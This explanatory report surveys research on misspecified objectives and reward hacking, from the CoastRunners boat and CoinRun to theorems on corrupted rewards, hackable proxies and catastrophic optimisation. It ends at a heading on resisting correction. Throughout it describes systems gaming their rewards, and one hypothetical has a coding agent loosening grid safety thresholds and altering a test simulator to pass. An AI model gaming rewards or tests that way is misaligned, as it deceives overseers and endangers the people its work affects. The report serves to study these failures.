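# Persistence of misspecified objectives under successful training

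## What a misspecified objective is

People who train an AI system must first define success in a form that a computer can calculate. Training then adjusts the system until it does well by that definition. A misspecified objective is a definition that differs from what the designers wanted, and the difference can remain even when training goes exactly as planned.

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016) describes a much-cited case in which OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would take the aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. After training,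 the program steered into an isolated lagoon and drove in a large circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored on average 20 percent more than human players, and more than it could have by completing the course normally, so the training succeeded by the measure the researchers had chosen.

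The boat was trained with reinforcement learning. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, called the reward, that depends on what happens. The reward function is the rule that computes this number. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, and it starts out close to random. The learning algorithm runs the agent, finds which actions tended to come before high reward, and adjusts the policy's many numerical parameters to make those actions slightly more likely. Over many repetitions of this step, the boat's steering improves from random to skilled.

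Other kinds of machine learning work in a similar way. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes training in general as gradually adjusting a model's parameters to reduce an objective function, a formula whose value is large when the model performs badly and small when it performs well. The designers of an image classifier, for example, want it to label any picture correctly. They can only calculate how many mistakes it makes on a fixed set of pictures that people have already labelled, so they train it to reduce that number.

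In a few domains the formula can capture everything people want. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives the example of chess, where the reward can be 1 for every winning position, −1 for every losing one and 0 for the rest. Protecting the queen needs no separate reward, because a player cares about the queen only as far as it helps to win. Van Roy writes that in more complex domains, specifying a suitable reward accurately is difficult and perhaps impossible. Designers in those domains use something they can measure instead.

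### Intended, specified and learned objectives

The intended objective is what the designers want the system to achieve, whether or not they can state it. For the boat, that was to finish the race fast. The specified objective is what they wrote down or built for training to optimise, which for the boat was the game's score. The learned objective is what the trained system's behaviour shows it to be pursuing, if it pursues anything consistently. The boat's behaviour suggested that it was pursuing three targets in a lagoon. Ortega and Maini (2018) call these three objectives the ideal, design and revealed specifications. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) uses their terms to define misspecification as the gap between the ideal and design specifications, which this report calls the intended and specified objectives.

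Rudner and Toner give the example of a robot that moves a mug. The designer wants the robot to put the mug in its new place within a certain time, without damaging the mug or anything else. The designer's formula might reward the robot for keeping its distance from other objects, and subtract points for slowness and for putting the mug in the wrong place. This formula uses distance as a proxy for avoiding damage and does not measure damage itself. A robot that put the mug in the right place on time, but set it down hard enough to crack it, would lose no points.

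The proxy reward is the score that the specified objective gives, and the computer calculates it throughout training. The true reward is the score that the intended objective would give. Usually nobody can calculate the true reward, since designers who could would train on it directly. The boat earned a higher proxy reward than human players did but failed at the one thing the true reward would have measured.

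The boat's behaviour is an example of what researchers call reward hacking or specification gaming, in which a system gains high proxy reward in a way its designers did not intend. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, attribute the fault to the specification, not the learning algorithm. In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm learned to flip the block upside down instead. They compare this with Move 37, which surprised human experts when the Go program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol. In both cases, an algorithm found a high-reward solution that people had not foreseen. Experts admired the move because winning at Go was the real aim, but nobody wanted an upturned block. Krakovna and colleagues know of no objective way to tell welcome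 surprises from unwelcome ones, so a strange solution does not by itself show that the reward was wrong.

### How designers get the objective wrong

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) sort designers' errors into three types, which they explain using road traffic and test with nine deliberately faulty rewards.

A designer may include every term that matters in the reward but weight the terms wrongly, which Pan and colleagues call misweighting. Suppose that a city wants short commutes and low carbon emissions, and uses acceleration to measure the emissions. Its true reward could be −(*T* + *λA*), where *T* is commute time, *A* is acceleration and *λ* is the weight the city really gives to emissions. If the designer gives *A* a weight smaller than *λ*, the trained system will produce too much pollution in return for small savings of time.

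A different mistake, called an ontological error, is to use the wrong concept in place of the right one. For example, congestion can mean that journeys take long or that vehicles move slowly. The two probably rise and fall together on most days, but they diverge if a few vehicles wait for a long time so that many others can drive fast. Average speed then goes up, even though the people in the waiting vehicles get home late.

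Designers can also make an error of scope, measuring the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. A city might monitor speeds only on highways because monitoring every road costs too much. A system that optimises highway speeds can then score well by pushing congestion onto local streets.

The boat's score is a conceptual error because it counts targets hit instead of progress. Krakovna and colleagues trace the error to reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent some reward on the way to a goal. Designers do this because an agent rewarded only at the finish line may never get there by chance, and so has nothing to learn from. But intermediate rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that the designer gives each situation a value and the agent receives the value of the situation it reaches minus the value of the one it leaves. Leaving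 aside any discounting of later rewards, a boat would gain nothing under this scheme by returning to where it started, whereas the targets in the lagoon rewarded it on every lap.

Some errors lie outside the reward formula. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that was meant to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The designer had made a false assumption about the simulator's physics, and they note that such assumptions often involve details nobody had thought about. The specified objective can be a handwritten formula, a set of labels, an automated grader that scores a model's outputs, or a reward model trained on people's judgements.

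### When the specified objective was right

A system can learn the wrong objective even when its designers reward the right thing. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to get there reliably. When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the agent still competently reached the right-hand end but generally ran straight past the coin.

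On the training levels, going right and going to the coin earned the same reward. The reward therefore did not favour either policy, and going right was apparently easier to learn. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, which DeepMind (2022) contrasts with specification gaming because it can occur even when the designers train with a correct specification.

Failing to learn is different from learning the wrong goal. An agent that falls into pits or gets stuck isn't pursuing a wrong goal, and its low score makes the failure obvious. Langosco and colleagues build this difference into a formal definition. Let *τ* be the sequence of situations and actions in one attempt. Let *p*_agt(*τ*) be the probability of that sequence if the system were pursuing some goal, averaged over the goals it might have. Let *p*_dev(*τ*) be its probability if the system were only following some rule without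 a goal, averaged over such rules. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the changed environment is low and yet, on average, *p*_agt(*τ*) > *p*_dev(*τ*), meaning that pursuit of a goal explains its behaviour better than the absence of one.

The definition does not specify which goal an agent has learned. That must always be inferred from behaviour, and behaviour on the training levels may fit several goals equally well. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the tall wall beside the coin rather than simply moving right, and researchers needed further experiments to favour "move right". Another agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the researchers offered it a yellow gem and a red line instead, it went to the gem 89 percent of the time. Nothing in its training had determined whether the goal was defined by colour or shape.

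Some would call the CoinRun case misspecification too. Krakovna's group and Kenton and colleagues both use "specification" broadly enough to include the training environment, and on that reading the designers erred by putting every coin in the same place. The narrower reading, which counts only what training optimises, is worth keeping because the two faults need different repairs. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it. Those levels helped because the reward was correct, so running past the coin reduced the agent's reward. More practice in the lagoon could not have helped the boat in the same way, because each lap there earned the points that the designers had chosen to reward.

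### Where the idea comes from

The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of misspecified objectives in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), before anyone had built learning machines on any scale. Programs that learned to play draughts could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, and Wiener expected similar machines to direct a push-button war eventually. Nobody could train them on real wars, so they would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning those games did not match what the country wanted, the machine might "win a nominal victory on points" even if the country did not survive. Wiener also described a bottle factory that runs for maximum productivity until unsaleable stock bankrupts the owner.

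Wiener concluded that people who use a machine too fast for them to interfere with should first make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want. Speed matters because a person who can step in may be able to correct a wrong purpose. But that person also needs information that shows the correction is necessary, and Wiener thought this information might well arrive too late. In his example, a factory owner learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

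Economics supplied a second source. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart observed that a regular statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern popularised it in 1997. The usual wording today is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Mathematicians began to formalise the idea only recently.

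*Embedded Agency* (2019) says that Goodhart's law amplifies misspecification, and lists four mechanisms taken from Manheim and Garrabrant. Two of them bear directly on training. The regressional form needs only an imperfect correlation between proxy and goal. For example, a basketball team that drafts players purely by height will get tall players, but not the best ones. In the extremal form, the search for a high score reaches cases where the correlation no longer holds at all. This form is more worrying because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning. The boat looks like an extremal case. Among boats that are actually racing, a higher score plausibly goes with covering more of the course, and a weak learner might never have gone beyond racing. How far a system goes beyond the range where the correlation holds depends on optimisation pressure, which is how hard it searches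 for proxy reward. That pressure can come from a larger model, longer training or more attempts.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, distinguished two ways that building a beneficial AI could fail. In a technical failure, the system does not work as its builders think it does. He illustrates this with a possibly apocryphal story about a neural network that seemed to recognise camouflaged tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. In a philosophical failure, the builders set out to make the wrong thing, so even complete success would help nobody. For example, someone might program an AI to bring about a particular political system, sincerely believing that it would make people happy. The designer has then specified a means to the intended objective instead of the objective itself, and the AI would pursue the wrong goal even if its code had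 no errors.

Yudkowsky distinguished technical failure, where a system doesn't work as its designer expects, from philosophical failure, where the designer tries to build the wrong thing. He considered the border between them thin, and a misspecified objective can be either kind of failure. OpenAI's researchers wanted their boat-racing agent to finish the race and were mistaken only in expecting the score to reflect that, so watching the agent play was enough to correct them. A designer who builds an AI to carry out a mistaken political theory could watch it work for a long time and approve of everything it did.

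Most designers are somewhere in between. They track the rising reward, compare it with human scores, and test the system on held-out examples. All of these figures normally come from the specified objective, so training may look successful even if that objective is wrong. Rudner and Toner expect crude errors to surface before deployment, and worry more about subtle ones that appear only after a long time or at large scale.

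## Mathematical results on why training does not reveal the error

Training adjusts a policy using its proxy reward and never uses the true reward. Suppose that two worlds have the same environment and the same proxy reward, and differ only in what the designers want. If training starts from the same policy and uses the same random numbers in both worlds, the first update is the same. The updated policy then acts the same way in both, earns the same proxy rewards and gets the same second update, and so on until training ends. The two runs therefore have identical reward curves and end in identical policies. The designers cannot tell from either run which world they are in, even though the trained system may do what they want in one world and do harm in the other.

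Designers also have knowledge from outside the run. OpenAI's researchers knew what a race was, so they could see that their boat was failing. Several theorems specify how much of this knowledge designers need and what can happen without it.

### A worked example

Suppose a system has three possible behaviours, A, B and C, which it chooses before training with probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. The proxy rewards for these behaviours are 0, 1 and 2, and the true rewards are 0, 1 and −5, so the proxy is right about A and B but badly wrong about C.

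A simple model of training multiplies each starting probability by exp(*β* × proxy reward), where *β* represents optimisation pressure, then rescales the three results to add up to 1. This rule gives the best possible trade-off between a high average proxy reward and closeness to the starting probabilities, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) models reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the same kind of exponential reweighting. RLHF trains a language model against a reward model that developers have fitted to people's judgements. In Gans's model, RLHF improves the output if the learned reward matches true quality, and can amplify the error if it does not.

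| *β* | Probability of C | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward if C is worth −5 | Mean true reward if C is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 1.56 | −2.47 | 1.56 |

Light optimisation helps. At *β* = 1 the system has mostly moved from A to B, which is a real improvement, and C is still rare. The mean true reward peaks at about 0.41 when *β* is near 0.76. Beyond that point, the growth of C lowers the mean true reward by more than the growth of B raises it. The mean proxy reward keeps rising smoothly, so it does not reveal the decline.

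If C were truly worth 2, the proxy would be perfect and more optimisation would always be better. If C were worth −20, even the lightest optimisation would do harm. The columns for *β*, the probability of C and the proxy reward would be the same whatever C's true worth, so a designer who sees only those columns cannot tell how far to optimise.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimisation of a general-purpose AI system turns harmful, and concludes that developers need a principled limit on optimisation. The example supports the premise but also shows a difficulty with the conclusion, because the right place for the limit depends on the same missing information about C.

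### Corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) turned the argument from identical runs into a theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In their model, every state of the world has a true reward between 0 and 1, and the agent observes a reward that may differ from it. The difference can come from a misspecified objective such as the boat's score, from a faulty sensor, or from the agent taking control of its own reward signal. They measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward the agent gets than one that knew from the start which world it was in.

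Everitt and colleagues' proof pairs each world with a mirror image. A state with a true reward of 0.9 in the original has a true reward of 0.1 in the mirror world, and the corruption differs so that every observed reward stays the same. An agent sees the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Over 100 steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 100, so an agent that earns 80 in one earns 20 in the other. If the designers cannot rule out any true reward function or any form of corruption, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. They did not find this result surprising, because they had assumed no connection between observed and true reward.

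They then made the problem much easier by assuming that some states have accurate rewards, that at most *q* of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent can still do almost as badly as possible, and so can a more careful agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward. Once either agent has explored every state, it settles in the one with the highest observed reward. But the same observed rewards could come from a world in which that state has the lowest true reward and the state with the lowest observed reward has the highest. This requires only two corrupt states. With 100 risky states, the agent would lose 0.99 per step out of a possible 1.

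The agents fail because they can observe the reward of a state only while they are in it. If a state has a falsely high reward, no observation made in another state can contradict it. Everitt and colleagues therefore studied "decoupled" feedback, in which an agent in one state can learn about the reward of another. For example, a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower could go to the kitchen and ask someone there how good it is to be in the shower.

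Suppose there are two states whose rewards are either 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. An ordinary agent observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could then be 0 and 1, both 0, or both 1. A decoupled agent can check both rewards from both states. If it observes 0 and 1 from each state, those rewards must be correct, since they could be wrong only if both states were corrupt. In general, the agent can learn every true reward in a finite expected time if it can observe each one either from a state known to be accurate or from more than 2*q* states, where *q* is the maximum number of corrupt states. In the second case, the reward observed from a majority of the states is the true one.

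This solution assumes that the corruption depends on where the agent is when it asks. That is true of a short-circuited sensor but usually not of a designer's mistake. The boat's scoring rule would give circling in the lagoon the same high value wherever it was calculated, so a majority vote among copies of that rule would be unanimous and wrong. Everitt and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, even an agent with decoupled feedback cannot tell a world with no corruption from one in which every state is corrupt in a consistent way. To correct a misspecified objective, designers need a source of evidence that does not share its mistake, and some reason to believe that it does not.

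### Unhackable proxies

A proxy can be useful without equaling the true reward. Designers might hope for a proxy that leaves out some detail but never ranks a policy above one with a higher true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call such a proxy unhackable. Let *J*₁(*π*) and *J*₂(*π*) be the expected rewards of a policy *π* under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies *π* and *π*′ with *J*₁(*π*) < *J*₁(*π*′) and *J*₂(*π*) > *J*₂(*π*′). Otherwise, it is unhackable.

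Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. If the robot either cleans a room or does not, with nothing in between, a proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because the kitchen is never worth more than a room that the proxy counts.

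The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans only the attic, with probability one half, has an expected proxy reward of 0.5 and an expected true reward of 0.5. A policy that always cleans the kitchen has a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. The first policy has the higher proxy reward but the lower true reward, so the proxy is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is trivial because it gives all policies the same score. A policy's expected reward is the sum, over all situations and actions, of the reward for taking that action in that situation multiplied by how often the policy does so. One can therefore picture each policy as a point whose coordinates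 are these frequencies. Policies with equal proxy reward lie on parallel flat surfaces, like the contour lines of an even slope, and so do policies with equal true reward. If the two sets of surfaces are not parallel, moving in some direction raises proxy reward and lowers true reward. The set of all stochastic policies has no gaps, so it contains two policies that differ in that direction.

The result still holds if we consider only policies within some margin of the best proxy reward, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because each of these sets still contains small solid regions of policy space.

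A finite set of policies is different because there are gaps between its policies. As the true reward shifts gradually towards one that reverses the order of some pair of policies, some pair must become tied before any pair changes places. Skalse and colleagues show that stopping at such a tie can give a reward that differs from the true one but never contradicts it. A non-trivial unhackable proxy of this kind exists for any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently. The cleaning robot's proxy worked because the robot had only eight combinations of rooms to choose from.

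However, the construction starts from the true reward, which the designer does not have. Skalse and colleagues show that a safe imperfect proxy exists for a restricted set of policies, but a designer would have to know enough about the true reward to recognise one. In the cleaning example, ignoring small differences between rooms is safe if the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2. It is not safe if the kitchen is worth 3, because the proxy then scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen, even though the kitchen is worth more than the two combined.

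### Leaving out something people value

Hackability is a yes-or-no property, so it does not measure how much harm a faulty proxy can do. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies how large the loss is when designers make the common error of leaving something out. In its model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but the robot's proxy includes only some of them. All *L* attributes draw on shared resources, so at some point the robot can increase one only by reducing another.

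Their example is a system that recommends content to users. True utility is the sum of four attributes its designers care about: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users' limited attention is the shared resource, so the squares of the four attributes may add up to no more than 100. The designers include revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, since well-being is extremely hard to measure. As the system optimises the proxy, true utility rises, levels off and then falls. True utility would be highest, at 20, if each attribute had a value of 5. At the proxy's maximum, revenue and engagement quality are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero, for a total of about 14.1. The researchers tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and each one eventually left true utility lower than at the start.

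Utility in this example can fall only so far. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove when optimising any fixed incomplete proxy will eventually push utility below any given level. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must become either physically impossible or undesirable. Second, it must be possible for an omitted attribute to fall very low, because the robot gains by taking resources from it as long as any remain. Diminishing returns are enough to meet the first condition, given some technical conditions. If each extra unit of resources put into revenue adds less utility than the one before, and the robot keeps taking those resources from well-being, the exchange must eventually reduce utility. The theorem holds for any optimisation method, but it assumes that the robot eventually pushes proxy utility as high as it can go.

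The same paper shows that changing the proxy during optimisation can prevent the loss. At regular intervals the person checks the state of the world and either gives the robot a new proxy or switches it off. Without further assumptions, the person can guarantee no better result than by switching it off at once, because the robot might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an "efficient" robot that reduces an omitted attribute only as far as it needs to in order to increase the proxy. The person should then include in the proxy the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources. Near the current state, anything that increases this proxy also increases true utility. The person updates the proxy when different attributes come to add the most utility, and a series of such steps improves utility as long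 as the robot changes the state slowly compared with the updates.

A stronger result follows if the robot can also hold every omitted attribute constant. At each step, the person includes the most and least important attributes in the objective, and the robot shifts resources from the least important to the most important. This process converges on the best possible state.

Updating works because it supplies information that a fixed proxy lacks. The person no longer has to write down everything they value in advance, but at every step they must know how much each attribute matters, including those the proxy omits. In the recommendation example, someone has to notice when well-being has become more valuable than further revenue, even though the designers left it out because it was so hard to measure. The person must also remain able to change the proxy or switch the robot off.

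### When optimising a fixed objective becomes catastrophic

Most known cases of reward hacking have done little harm. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when the same kind of error would lead to catastrophe in a more capable system. They consider objectives that reward only outcomes, regardless of how the agent brings them about. The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, and the agent then finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

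Marklund and colleagues compare two agents that know nothing about what the designer wants. One is a robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which will probably fall over and lie there. The other is a superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly generated function of its camera images. It would rearrange the world to produce images that score highly on that function, and might make the world unrecognisable. The superintelligent robot does far more damage than the untrained one. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the performance levels of these two robots.

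This could also happen with a less arbitrary proxy. Suppose a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few power outages and for passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which the software triggers when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent can reduce outages by loosening the thresholds and keep passing the tests by altering the simulator. Both changes raise the proxy reward, and together they create a serious risk of a large blackout. The designer could forbid these changes once someone had thought of them, but there may be too many others to list.

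The main theorem puts a lower limit on how much information about the true reward the proxy must contain if the agent is to stay above the threshold. The number of bits must be at least

(1/*p*) × KL(*V*† ‖ *v*).

Here *V*† is the threshold and *v* is roughly the value of optimising an objective unrelated to what the designer wants. The KL term is the divergence between two coins that land heads with those probabilities, and it grows as *v* approaches zero. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over the environments a capable agent might face, that the agent could bring it about if it tried, and *p* is the highest of these chances. If *p* is tiny, the designer cannot describe just one good outcome, because it will probably be unreachable. The proxy has to identify a list of roughly 1/*p* good alternatives.

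The size of this requirement depends on numbers that nobody has measured. If the threshold is 0.5, *v* is 0.001 and *p* is one in a billion, the formula gives about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is large but feasible. Marklund and colleagues get far higher figures for the coding agent because they suppose that one safe outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the designer might need millions or billions of them.

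The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so that learning how good one outcome is gives no information about any other. But people's judgements of different outcomes are related. Someone who wants to avoid one blackout, for example, wants to avoid nearly all of them. A second version of the theorem allows for this by sorting outcomes into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same true reward, and rewards are independent between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that *p* could still be tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be reachable in the same environments. But a group as broad as "the grid keeps running" would be reachable in almost any environment, and 1/*p* would then be close to 1. The size of *p* therefore depends heavily on how finely people's preferences divide up the possible outcomes. Both versions also assume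 that what the designer wants is independent of what the environment makes possible.

Regret, the measure that Everitt and colleagues used, cannot identify a catastrophe. An agent that cures one disease when it could have cured ten has high regret but has still done good. Later in 2026, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposed a scale with two reference points. Baseline value is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. Orthogonal value is the value of a simple course of events unrelated to what people want, such as random blocks replacing a carefully built city in Minecraft. In exact calculations for a small grid environment, baseline value was about 7.8 and orthogonal value was 0, so an agent that scored 3.9 would have lost about half of the value between the two points. A robot that knocks over a vase falls only slightly below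 the baseline. Later theorems can measure performance against this scale, but the definition does not predict that any particular system will cause a catastrophe.

The earlier paper also contains a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. Some proxy and some positive level of optimisation pressure do better than an uninformed policy, however few bits of information the designer can supply. The proof requires only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value. It shows that a useful level of pressure exists, but not how to find it. The paper leaves open whether an agent could avoid catastrophe by continually updating its objective from what it learns about people.

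### What the guarantees assume

These results can be criticized for concerning worst cases, and Skalse and colleagues accept much of that criticism, writing that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Under their definition, a proxy reward is hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, even if training would never find either policy. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change would have a low proxy reward and a very high true reward. The possibility of such a policy makes the dishwashing reward hackable, but nobody needs to worry that training will fail to find it. The theorem also does not establish how likely training is to move from a good policy to a bad one, or how large the loss would be. Similarly, Everitt and colleagues obtained their most general result by allowing every possible form of corruption, including forms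 that no designer would take seriously.

Under more favourable assumptions, Everitt and colleagues prove a guarantee for quantilisation, a method that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent picks at random from all states whose observed reward is above some cut-off, instead of going to the state with the highest. If false rewards are rare among the high ones, the agent will probably pick a good state. When at most 0.1 percent of states are corrupt, and the environment is easy in the ways described earlier, the agent loses at most about 0.06 per step, compared with nearly 1 for agents that always seek the maximum. But the designer needs to know roughly how many states are corrupt to choose the right cut-off. In the example with three behaviours, picking at random between B and C would give a mean true reward of −2, because half of the high-scoring behaviours are bad.

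Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy because it seems to follow the true reward in the behaviour they have in mind. They therefore take a trusted base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and require a positive correlation *r* between proxy and true reward in the situations and actions that occur under it. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulator, average speed correlated with short journeys under human driving, but not once the trained cars blocked the on-ramps to a highway, which human drivers rarely do.

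Their theorem limits how far optimisation can go wrong:

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × *χ*²)].

Gains are measured relative to the base policy, in units of each reward's standard deviation under that policy. The chi-squared divergence, *χ*², measures how differently the two policies behave, and it grows very quickly if the new policy often does things that the base policy rarely does. If the proxy gain is larger than the square-root term, the true reward must have improved. The theorem does not guarantee that a policy meeting this condition exists, and it does not apply to a policy that reaches situations the base policy never reaches.

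The theorem applies to the worked example if the starting probabilities are taken as the base policy. The correlation between proxy and true reward is about 0.41. At *β* = 1, the formula guarantees that the mean true reward has risen by at least 0.049, and the actual rise is 0.058. At *β* = 2, it does not guarantee any improvement, and the true reward has fallen well below its starting value. A designer who knew *r* could therefore have stopped before this decline.

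Developers who use RLHF usually penalise a model for choosing different actions from the base policy in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no such limit on actions can give a similar guarantee when actions have lasting effects, because small differences can add up. They tested this in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, where the true reward measured health and the proxy prioritised saving money on insulin. A policy that gave only slightly less insulin each time took patients far outside the healthy range of blood glucose. Training on the proxy with no limit lowered the true reward from −72.6 thousand under the base policy to −599.0 thousand. The best limit on actions gave −73.4 thousand, no improvement on the base policy. A chi-squared limit on the situations and actions that the policy reached gave −47.6 thousand, close to the −43.4 thousand from training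 on the true reward. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two kinds of limit are the same.

Those results are encouraging, but for each method the researchers reported the limit strength that produced the highest true reward. A designer who cannot measure the true reward cannot choose the strength that way. The theorem suggests a value, but calculating it requires *r*, which depends on the true reward. If C were worth 2 in the worked example, the correlation would be 1 and no limit would be necessary, but the training run would look the same.

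Designers could estimate *r* by asking people to judge a sample of the base policy's behaviour, but rare behaviour makes this unreliable. A sample of 50 behaviours has about a 60 percent chance of not including C. If C is missing, the designers would find perfect agreement between the proxy and people's judgements, and would conclude that they could optimise as hard as they liked. Sampling throughout training would work better, since C makes up 14 percent of behaviour at *β* = 2 and 58 percent at *β* = 4. This would reveal the error, provided that the people judging could recognise C as bad.

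## Whether a more capable system would correct the error itself

The designers in the worked example could stop training before behaviour C took over only if someone could recognise C as bad. A capable enough AI system might recognise this itself. If it understood people well, it could work out that nobody who trains a racing program wants a boat to circle in a lagoon, and it could ignore the score and race. Misspecification would then be a problem mainly for weak systems, and would fade as systems improved.

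The mathematical results do not rule out that a more capable system would correct the error itself. The argument from identical training runs compares two worlds in which people want different things but the system receives the same data. In practice, if people wanted something different, the evidence of what they want, such as books, emails and complaints, would usually differ too. A system that learns from this evidence has information that the proxy reward lacks, but whether it would act on that information is an open question.

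People have argued about this since at least the 2000s. In 2001 Bill Hibbard suggested training a simple system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, then building an intelligent system to maximise the happiness the first system recognised. Yudkowsky objected that the result might be a galaxy filled with tiny smiley faces. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) recounts Hibbard's answer that such an AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy, yet too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

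### Understanding is not adoption

Soares (2015) argues in *The Value Learning Problem* that a system could recognize that its designers did not mean for it to build smiley faces and build them anyway. Soares describes a system with a world model, which predicts the outcome of each available action, and a rating, which gives each predicted outcome a value. The system takes the action with the highest-rated outcome. Learning what the designers meant improves the world model, because it is a fact about the world, but it does not change the rating unless the designers built the rating to depend on it.

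Suppose a boat-racing system that maximizes points predicts 1,000 points for finishing the race and 1,200 for staying in the lagoon. If it reads its designers' emails and learns that they wanted it to finish, neither prediction changes, so it stays in the lagoon. The emails would matter if its objective were to do what the evidence suggests its designers want, because they would then affect which action scores higher. Soares's proposal to build systems that learn what to value uses this approach.

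In Hibbard's design, the larger system chooses actions by the recogniser's score, even if it knows that a smiling mechanical doll is not a happy person. Soares adds that patching the objective would not help much. If the designers insist on real humans, the system might drug them, and if they forbid drugs, it might stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains directly. Each patch rules out one way of getting a high count of smiles, but the system still maximises the count. According to Soares, Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

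Soares gives the example of contraception. People know that sex is pleasurable because pleasure led their ancestors to reproduce, yet this knowledge does not make them find contraceptives abhorrent. The comparison is loose because, as Soares concedes, evolution has no intentions. But it does show that an intelligent being can understand the process that shaped its desires without adopting that process's "purpose".

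*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states the general claim as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goals could be. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. David Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate action without some desire supports the thesis, but Bostrom argues that the thesis does not depend on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate on their own, a strong enough standing desire could override them, or a highly intelligent system might never form them.

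A critic could object that some goals are irrational, and that a very intelligent agent would see this. Bostrom considers Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning, and planning ability is what makes a system powerful. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, so it does not establish that training will produce a brilliant planner with a bad goal, or how often that would happen.

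### Why a system might resist correction

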